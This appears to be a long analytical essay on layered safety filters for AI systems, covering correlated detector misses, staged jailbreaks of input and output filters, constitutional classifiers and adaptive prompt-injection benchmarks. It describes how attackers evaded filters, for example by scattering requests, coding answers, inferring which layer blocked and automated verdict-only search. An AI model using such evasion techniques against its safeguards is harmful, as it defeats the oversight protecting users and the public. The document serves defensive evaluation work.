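If two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks independently, their joint miss rate is p₁p₂. If both miss the same share p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is

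p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the second term disappears. For two checks that each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. If ρ is 1, the checks miss the same attacks and the second adds nothing. The joint miss rate cannot exceed that of the best single check, because an attack that evades all the checks must evade that one too. The correlation can also be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer attacks than multiplication predicts.

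A given correlation matters more when each check misses few attacks. If two checks each miss half of all attacks, a correlation of 0.2 raises their joint miss rate from 25% to 30%. If they each miss 1%, the same correlation raises it from 0.01% to 0.21%, about 21 times as high.

### Why separately built checks fail together

Even teams that never talk to each other usually don't make independent mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why for N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task and the system uses the majority answer.

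Applied to detectors, the argument starts with all the checks that competent teams might build. Let θ(x) be the share of those checks that would miss attack x, so that θ measures how hard each attack is to detect. Two checks picked at random both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all attacks, this gives

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ, and so the average miss rate of one check. The variance is zero only if every attack is equally hard to detect. In all other cases, separately built checks will on average miss the same attacks more often than multiplication predicts, even if their builders have shared nothing.

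Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither toss affects the other, because both coins are tossed under the same condition.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to detect and each check misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each check misses 91% of those. Overall, each check misses 10%. Even if the misses are independent among the easy attacks and among the hard ones, the joint miss rate is

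0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083

Two checks therefore miss 8.3% of attacks, not 1%. A third check only reduces this to 7.5%, and ten checks would still miss 3.9%.

An attacker who sends only hard attacks passes both checks 83% of the time, but a test might not reveal this. If only 1% of the attacks in a test collection were hard, each check would miss 1.9% of the collection and the pair would miss 0.8%. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that inputs keep arriving in the same proportions, and an adaptive attacker changes those proportions. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures, whose probability varies from input to input.

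Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under two methods, and p_A and p_B the average miss rates, the joint miss rate is

p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if attacks that are hard for one check tend to be easy for the other, and the pair misses fewer attacks than two independent checks would. In the example, the designer could keep the first check and replace the second with one that misses 11% of the easy attacks but only 1% of the hard ones. The new check also misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.19%. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past both checks less than 1% of the time.

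A second check is most useful if it is good at catching the attacks the first one misses. A second list of attack phrases would probably add little, because a paraphrase that avoids one list may avoid both. A check on the model's answer might add more. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that basic lessons from research on reliable software apply to security, including lessons about independence between layers.

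### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

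Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened on 1,255 cases, including two where eight programs failed at once. Many of the shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or course can't explain them all.

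Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder for everyone.

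Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They blamed a "casual programming process", insufficient testing and the lack of strict rules to keep the programmers apart. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

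Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had published no test of whether failures were independent. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had tested 20 programs written by methods close to those the critics recommended, and had also rejected independence.

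The reply dealt well with the claim that poor programming had produced the result. It did not settle how much other development methods might reduce the overlap, since nobody had compared them in a controlled experiment. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* with Cai and Vouk. The paper reported a new experiment and still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic".

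Knight and Leveson still found that redundancy helped. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.000001. The experiment covered only one short geometry problem, so its figures can't be applied directly to detectors. The test cases were also random, whereas an attacker would look for inputs on which several programs fail.

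*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. The study used five coding tools with 23 underlying models and had each program written in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

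Writing programs in different languages did not reliably make them fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues examined 146 pairs in which the two programs were written in different languages and each had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of this improvement came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173, so voting helped the other programs much less than the drop from 387 to 131 would suggest.

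### Security products tested in pairs

The closest evidence for layered detectors comes from tests by the company NSS Labs. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) compares which attacks 37 commercial security products missed in those tests. Twenty-four of the products were firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, which block attacks as they cross a network. The other 13 were endpoint products, such as antivirus software, which run on the computer under attack. The attacks were known exploits, which use a flaw in a piece of software to take control of it or disable it.

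| Products | Average miss rate, one product | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network devices | 5.8% | about 0.34% | 0.8% |
| Endpoint products | 45.4% | about 20.6% | 26.0% |

A second network device caught most of the attacks that the first one missed, but the pair still missed more than twice as many as multiplying their miss rates would predict. The third column is only a rough guide because it squares an average miss rate, and some products were much better than others. Frei also multiplied the two miss rates for each pair. The prediction was too low for 554 of the 606 pairs (91%), and for 58 pairs the measured rate was more than ten times the prediction. Only 19 pairs (3%) caught every exploit.

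A few attacks that are very hard to detect can greatly affect these figures. Nine firewalls tested in 2013 missed an average of 4.0% of 1,711 exploits, and pairs of them missed an average of 0.87%. Eight exploits, or 0.47% of the collection, got past all nine firewalls. Those eight account for more than half of the average pair's misses, and no combination of the nine firewalls could have missed fewer. A calculation that assumed the firewalls' misses were independent predicted that no exploit would get past more than three.

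The evidence for endpoint products is much weaker because the test used only 43 exploits. On average, both products in a pair missed about 11 of them, while multiplying their miss rates predicts about nine. A slightly different choice of exploits could have removed the difference.

Frei attributes the overlap to vendors relying on the same sources of information about threats and vulnerabilities. If so, products may share blind spots even for attacks that are not inherently hard to detect, and buying from two vendors may not help. Frei advises companies to choose combinations that work well together instead of just adding more products. The miss rates apply only to static attacks, and they are out of date because the tests took place in 2012 and early 2013.

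In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo found much less overlap. They used deliberately vulnerable computers to follow links in spam emails and recorded the attacks that infected them. They then tested more than 40 products on the material each was designed to inspect, such as the email, the link, the network traffic or the malicious file. They grouped similar attacks into 36 clusters. On average, the products' detections overlapped only slightly more than independent detections would have, and some pairs overlapped less.

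The best antivirus program detected 29 clusters, and the best service for identifying dangerous websites detected 22. Both missed the same three clusters, close to the 2.7 expected if their misses were independent. The network monitor Snort detected two of those three, and SpamAssassin detected all three. A program that reads the email and one that scans the file use different evidence, so their hard cases may differ, as in Littlewood and Miller's model.

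However, 36 clusters are too few to measure a small correlation accurately, and all the attacks came from mass spam, which suits a spam filter. Small correlations also matter more than Boggs and colleagues suggest. In their example, two products detect 90% and 80% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.2, and they expect the pair to detect slightly less than 98%. The version of the formula for unequal miss rates gives 95.6%, so the joint miss rate more than doubles, from 2% to 4.4%.

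Detection rates also depend on the age of the attacks. The average product in this study detected 11.3 of the 36 clusters on the first test, but the average rose to 27.3 in the following weeks as vendors updated their products. A joint miss rate measured on old attacks could therefore be far lower than the rate on the day those attacks first appeared.

*Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on software redundancy, concludes that assuming independence is not tenable, so it is necessary to measure how strongly failures depend on each other. This is hard, partly because it takes so many attacks. If a pair of checks catches all 300 attacks in a test, the result only supports a joint miss rate below about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 attacks. Similarly, *The Infeasibility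 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

### Shared errors among language models

Designers who use several language models as layers often hope that models from different companies will have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public collections of results. In one collection, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

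Models from the same company agreed on more errors, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing a weak model with a stronger one may therefore reduce misses, but the other layers may miss a larger share of those that remain.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the joint miss rate, which is how often both are wrong. A filter that labels each input "attack" or "harmless" has only one possible wrong answer, so two filters that are both wrong about an input always agree. Their designer needs to know how often both are wrong about the same input.

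Other studies counted the questions that every model got wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all missed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, or roughly 1.3%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models all missed 1.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have missed only about 0.003% of the questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time. The majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

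Some of the questions that every model missed may have had mistakes in their answer keys. The studies also tested knowledge rather than the ability to detect attacks, and nobody had written the questions to fool several models at once. The studies give a reason to expect shared misses in language-model filters, but not an estimate of how many.

Shared errors can also affect a model that checks another model's work. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, a judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A service that uses related models as its agent and its filter could have the same problem. In the PRETEXT tests, the same model scanned a malicious skill and then acted as the victim, so wording that persuaded the scanner might also have persuaded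 the victim.

### How false alarms add up

Adding a layer can't increase the joint miss rate, but it can increase false alarms. If any layer can block an input, a harmless one has to pass them all. Let fᵢ be the false alarm rate of layer i. If the false alarms are independent, the total false alarm rate is

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Five layers with a false alarm rate of 1% each would block 4.9% of harmless inputs, and ten would block 9.6%. With ten layers, a service that receives 10,000 harmless requests a day would block about 960 of them.

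Overlap between the layers helps with false alarms. A student who quotes a known attack phrase may set off three checks, but the service blocks the message only once. The combined false alarm rate ranges from the highest single rate, if the layers all flag the same harmless inputs, to the sum of all the rates, if they never flag the same ones. Ideally, the layers would raise false alarms on the same inputs but miss different attacks.

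A designer can also reduce false alarms by requiring more than one check to flag an input before the system blocks it. The table shows the effect for three independent checks that each miss 10% of attacks and flag 2% of harmless inputs.

| The system blocks an input if | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| any check flags it | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| at least two checks flag it | 2.8% | 0.12% |
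| all three checks flag it | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

This is a hand-weighted detector in which each check is a signal worth one point and the threshold is 1, 2 or 3. The good results in the second row depend heavily on the checks being independent. With the easy and hard attacks from the earlier example, a system that required two flags would miss 9.8% of attacks, almost as many as a single check.

A second layer adds false alarms, so it should be compared with lowering the threshold on the first. Akinrele and Gowda's linear model detected 29% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 42% at 10%. A designer who can accept a 10% false alarm rate could instead run two models of this quality at 5% each. If the two are independent, together they flag 9.75% of harmless inputs and detect about 50% of attacks, compared with 42% for one model at 10%. But if the correlation between their misses is above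 about 0.37, the pair detects less than 42%, and the designer would do better to lower the threshold on a single model, unless the two models' false alarms also overlap.

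## Attacks that pass one layer at a time

Even when layers miss attacks independently, their joint miss rate applies only to attackers who learn nothing from being blocked. Suppose a service has three independent layers, and each lets through one in 100 of the texts an attacker might try. Only one text in a million passes all three, so an attacker who tries texts blindly needs about a million attempts.

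An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a text can work in stages. They look for something that passes the first layer, which takes about 100 tries. They keep it and change the rest of the text until it passes the second layer, and then do the same for the third. The whole search takes about 300 tries. If layer i lets through a share pᵢ of texts, the expected numbers of tries are

blind search: 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

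one layer at a time: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ

A fourth layer like the others would increase the number of tries needed for blind search from a million to 100 million, but for staged search only from 300 to 400.

The staged figure depends on two assumptions. The attacker must be able to see which layer blocked a text, or to test each layer separately. Whatever got past the first layer must also still work after the attacker adds something to get past the second.

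Solutions often interfere with each other. In the invented chatbot filter, encoding an attack phrase hid it from one signal but set off another. If only one set of solutions in ten works when combined, and the attacker starts again after each failure, the search takes about 3,000 tries. In the worst case, after every change made for a later layer, the text has a fresh 1-in-100 chance of passing each earlier layer. Finding a text that passes the third layer takes about 100 tries, and only one in 10,000 such texts also passes the first two, so the attacker is back to about a million tries. Solutions can also get past every layer but spoil the attack, for example by confusing the model that is supposed to answer.

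### A staged attack on two filters

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of attack on a pipeline they had built. The pipeline protected Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download, with an input filter for requests and an output filter for answers. Both filters used Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, with written instructions and a few examples. *STACK* appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026.

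The test questions came from ClearHarm, a collection of weapons-related requests with no plausible innocent purpose. An attack succeeded on a question if at least one of 40 rephrasings got an answer that a judging model rated as harmful and gave the maximum scores for detail and persuasiveness.

| What the attacker could learn from the target | Questions answered | Computing used to prepare the attack |
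|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a standard attack that rephrases requests persuasively) | 0% | none against these filters |
| Which layer had blocked each request | 71% | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 |
| Very little (prepared on a substitute pipeline) | 33% | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |

A GPU-hour is one hour on one specialised processor. These figures leave out what McKenzie and colleagues call considerable experimentation to find good settings. The 71% is the best result from four combinations of solutions, so it slightly overstates how well the method works, although a real attacker could also make several combinations and keep the best.

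The filters had every advantage. The researchers had set them to refuse 15% of harmless queries, which they consider far too many for most services. A service with 10,000 harmless requests a day would turn away 1,500 of them. (The rate on ordinary traffic might be lower, because the harmless collection included questions that models often refuse by mistake.)

The text added to get past the filters limited the staged attack more than the filters themselves did. The same attack texts succeeded only slightly more often with the filters off than with them on, so the attack had almost completely neutralised the filters. But those texts worked less well on the unprotected model than the standard attack did, because the additions sometimes distracted the model, which gave less useful answers or drifted off the subject. McKenzie and colleagues expect a search that accounts for this to do better.

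They conclude that layers do help against ordinary attacks, since their pipeline cut the standard attack's success rate to zero. They also conclude that a service can take away much of the staged attacker's advantage by hiding which layer blocked a request.

The evidence for the second conclusion is indirect, because the researchers did not run the staged attack against a pipeline that hid this information. The drop from 71% to 33% does not cleanly measure how much hiding the information helps, since the two attacks also differed in search settings and computing budgets. To save time, the researchers chose the best texts from the substitute by testing them on the target's filters separately, which an outsider could not do. An attacker with less access might have scored below 33%, and one who spent more than $30 might have scored above it.

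### What it costs to hide the layer

McKenzie and colleagues found weaknesses in two commercial systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, by attacking their components one at a time. The Claude API showed users which component had blocked a request. GPT-5 did not, but an attacker could infer this from the system's behavior over several queries.

One remedy is to make all refusals look alike. A filter's fixed message is easy to tell apart from a refusal the model wrote, so McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the model write the filter's refusals too.

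Timing can still reveal which layer blocked a request. If an input filter takes a tenth of a second and the model takes ten seconds to write an answer, a refusal that arrives almost at once must have come from the filter. To prevent this, the service can run flagged requests through all the remaining stages and throw away the answer before refusing. This costs little on ordinary traffic if the filter rarely blocks anything. During an attack, however, the operator would pay for a full answer to each of the attacker's blocked requests.

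Output filters are harder to disguise. Many services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so if a filter cuts the answer off halfway, the user can see which layer acted and roughly what triggered it. An attacker might also collect the beginnings of several blocked answers and piece them together. Holding back each answer until the filter has checked all of it would solve both problems, but every user would have to wait longer.

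Hiding which layer blocked a request also leaves honest users unsure whether to reword it, report a false alarm or give up. And it doesn't stop attackers from practising on a single layer elsewhere, since some companies offer their filters as separate services or release similar ones. McKenzie and colleagues advise restricting access to such filters and training them on private data, so that they differ from any substitute an attacker might practise on.

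### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic built the best-documented commercial example of such a pipeline. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input filter and an output filter trained on examples that a model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Each filter was meant to catch attacks that the other missed. According to the research paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the input filter can catch attempts to get around the output filter.

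The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most or all of a set of forbidden questions. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak a prototype. Nobody found a strategy that got detailed answers to all ten questions, despite a reward of up to $15,000. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

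A revised version raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack it for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Four got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful participants disguised the model's answers so that the output filter missed them, or replaced suspicious words with harmless ones.

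The participants had better feedback than a criminal would. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough to count as harmful, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. The filters also stayed the same all week. But a week is a short time for a strongly motivated attacker.

### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how further testing broke the two-filter design. Attackers got a forbidden request past the input filter by scattering it among harmless-looking pieces, and got the answer past the output filter by asking for it in coded language. Neither filter checked both the request and the answer, so attackers could work out how to evade each one separately.

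These attacks made the model less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this kind. Guessing would have scored about 25%.

The researchers replaced the input filter with one that reads the request and then monitors the answer in light of it. McKenzie and colleagues had avoided this arrangement in their own pipeline because they worried that text that fooled the input filter would also fool a second filter that could see it. In Anthropic's tests, seeing both the request and the answer seemed to help more than it hurt. The table compares the old design with three newer ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

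| Design | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, larger filter if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

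The probe in the last row is a weighted sum of numbers the protected model already computes while writing an answer, so running it takes almost no extra compute. If its score is high enough, a larger filter also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The probe's scores agreed with the larger filter's less than a second ordinary filter's scores did, so the probe and the larger filter are less likely to miss the same attacks.

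Testers spent about 1,736 hours on this final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. In the old design, they had found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each.

These counts are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. The tests also differed in other ways, including the model being protected and, for at least one design, the questions and prizes. The volunteers were not the strongest attackers. They found no universal jailbreak in the third design, but experts outside the prize program did, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

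Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a model, and describes its refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The saving in computation is large, but the drop in refusals is less certain. The 0.38% figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% given for the old design in the paper's table.

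Running the larger filter only on exchanges that the probe flags saves compute but gives up some of the protection of two full layers. An attacker who can fool the probe has no second check to beat. Anthropic argues that a model's internal state is much harder to manipulate than its output, but McKenzie and colleagues cite researchers who got around monitors of this type. Cunningham and colleagues leave a margin by setting the probe's threshold low. The probe sent 5.5% of all traffic to the larger filter, about 110 times the share that the system finally refused. Any extra delay for those exchanges might show an attacker that the probe had fired, and sending everything to the larger filter to hide this would use up most of the saved compute.

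### An automated search that sees only the verdict

People had needed thousands of hours to find a single universal jailbreak in the public version of the first system. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a program found one for about $330. Some UK AISI staff also worked on STACK.

The program's only feedback is whether a filter flagged a text, not how close the text came to passing. A strong filter flags nearly every early attempt, so the program can't tell which attempts are better. It therefore trains on easier cases, where the verdict could go either way and a small improvement can change it.

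The search took about 660,000 queries. On biological-misuse questions not used in the search, the average score for harmful detail rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with additional prompting. A search against GPT-5's input filter took about 800,000 queries and $210, and reached 75.6%.

The program attacked only the filters. To get past the model's own refusals, the researchers added an ordinary jailbreak written by a person, which they say is much easier to find. They found a way past each layer separately and then combined the two, as in the 300-try search.

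In this case the solutions hardly interfered with each other. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology questions. The attack got past the filter then in use, which read both sides of the exchange, 92% to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. The heavy losses that Cunningham and colleagues measured were therefore specific to the attacks they tested, and defenders can't count on other attacks causing similar losses.

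UK AISI had some advantages over a criminal. Its accounts were exempt from bans, while an ordinary account would probably be closed after so many flagged requests. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop attackers less skilled than these. Both companies have since added defenses against the method. UK AISI also recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a better filter for single exchanges may not be enough.

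### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a broader set of filters, released in June 2026, that cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Outside testers in a prize program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

The filters intervene in just under 5% of sessions. Many more users will notice them than before, although the earlier figure of 0.05% isn't comparable because it counted single requests and covered a much narrower range of subjects. The service passes a flagged request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, and tells the user. This is the opposite of what McKenzie and colleagues recommend, since the notice shows that a filter intervened. Without the notice, though, users would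 get answers from a weaker model than the one they had chosen and not know why.

Almost immediately, people claimed to have broken the filters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one claim that Anthropic rejected. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Their report led the US government to impose export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

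Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The 99% is a result against a static attack, so it doesn't show how many tries someone would need to find a variant that passes the filter.

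Another layer checks conversations after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the model assesses each conversation for signs of misuse and rates how urgently a person should review it. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they leave out any misuse it also missed. The check comes too late to stop the answer it examines, but if the service keeps the assessment to itself, attackers can't see which attempts were flagged and so can't work out how to evade this layer separately.

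## How to test a detector against an attacker who adapts

A static test measures how well a detector does against a fixed list of attacks. To learn how it would do against an attacker who adapts, testers have to try to break it, and the result depends partly on their skill and persistence. Recent studies show that the two kinds of result can differ widely.

### What static tests hide

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, set three language models against each other in 21 tasks, such as reviewing code or answering support tickets. The attacker controlled one part of the input, such as an email, and won if the defender did something the task forbade, such as revealing a password. After each failure, the attacker saw the defender's answer and could try again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender started each round afresh,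 as if in a new conversation. The table shows the share of 315 contests that each defender lost within a given number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have rated all three models as nearly perfect. The later successes came partly from learning from earlier attempts, not just from having more tries. In a smaller experiment on three of the tasks, where every attacker had up to 15 attempts, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not see them won none. However, the researchers had revised the tasks partly to let attacks succeed over several rounds, so the difference may be smaller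 elsewhere.

The averages also hide weaknesses on particular tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have similar overall rates, but in a follow-up Opus gave away a password in 30 of 60 contests and GPT-5.4 in only 6. Gemini gave it away in 3, but it accepted forged review scores for a conference paper in 26 of 60, compared with 1 for GPT-5.4 and none for Opus. A real attacker would choose a task where the target is weak.

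Jain, Hartmann and Li then replayed the messages from 62 successful attacks. The messages worked again 67% of the time on the same model, but only 12% of the time on the other two models. A list of attacks that beat one model is therefore a poor test of another.

The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, reported a similar gap in January 2025 after testing an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one the testers developed against this agent succeeded 81% of the time. In another test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

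The gap varies from one system to the next, so designers can't correct for it by adding a safety margin to a static result. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared 15 commercial models against single-prompt and multi-turn attacks, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. Three Amazon models resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

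A detector that calculates how unusual an input is can work perfectly against random changes and fail completely against changes calculated to fool it. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) examines how an insider could smuggle data out of a company that stores documents as long lists of numbers for a language model to search. The insider hides the data in small changes to those numbers. Wanger compared random changes with changes calculated to fool a particular detector, under the same size limit. Against random changes, the better of two detectors had an area under the ROC curve of 1.000, meaning it rated every altered list as more suspicious than every clean one. The area fell to 0.000 against the calculated changes, meaning the ranking was fully reversed.

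An area of zero means the attacker overshot. A defender who flagged the lists that looked most normal would have caught all of the attacker's lists, so a careful attacker would aim for the middle of the range. Wanger also did not check whether hidden data would survive the calculated changes, so the experiment shows that an attacker can fool the detector, but not that the attacker could smuggle hidden data past it.

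*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested protection for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The attacker slightly alters sensor readings so that a healthy machine seems worn out, or a failing one seems healthy. A standard detector measures how far a set of readings lies from normal ones, allowing for how the sensors usually vary together. An attacker who tuned the changes to this detector defeated it on 50.4% of the test readings.

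### Seven steps

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the mistakes that had led researchers to overrate their own defenses, including some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner had defeated. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that defeated or seriously weakened thirteen more defenses, all from leading conferences. Almost all the designers of those defenses had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but many designers reuse an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

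Both papers deal mainly with image classifiers, but most of their advice applies to any detector with a score and a threshold. Combined with later work on language models, it gives this protocol:

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget.
2. Fix the threshold and measure the false alarm rate before attacking.
3. Count an attack as a success only if it still does its work after editing.
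4. Attack each part of the detector, then the whole.
5. Raise the budget until success levels off, then try a different kind of attack.
6. Have people attack the detector as well as programs.
7. Publish the code, including the code of the attacks.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training image classifiers on attacked pictures still holds up against adaptive attacks. But it works less well for large models, doesn't protect against kinds of changes that weren't in the training pictures, and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

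### Setting the terms in advance

The first step gives testers a claim they can disprove. No experiment can settle whether a filter "stops jailbreaks". For the invented chatbot filter, a testable claim might be that attackers will get useful answers to at most 5% of a given list of forbidden requests, even if they know all the weights, can reword messages freely and have 1,000 tries per request. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to stay within the limits stated in the claim. Beating the filter by uploading a picture is worth knowing about, but it doesn't disprove a claim about text.

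The permitted changes also have to suit the field, since a limit on the change to each pixel would mean nothing for malware.

The second step stops designers from adjusting the detector to the attacks they have just seen. Without it, the designer of the invented filter could lower the threshold to catch an attack that had got through, without reporting the extra false alarms. If the threshold can still change, the detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend an ROC curve for any defense that rejects inputs.

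Designers also need to measure false alarms while the detector runs as it will in service. The monitor in *ConfGuard* compares each new estimate of a machine's remaining life with recent estimates it has accepted. Arunkumar and colleagues first set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless readings judged one at a time, but once the monitor was running, it flagged 14% of harmless readings in one dataset. After a rejection, it kept comparing new estimates with old accepted ones, which made further rejections more likely. They then set the threshold using whole machine histories, and the monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless readings across all their test data.

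### Whether the attack still works

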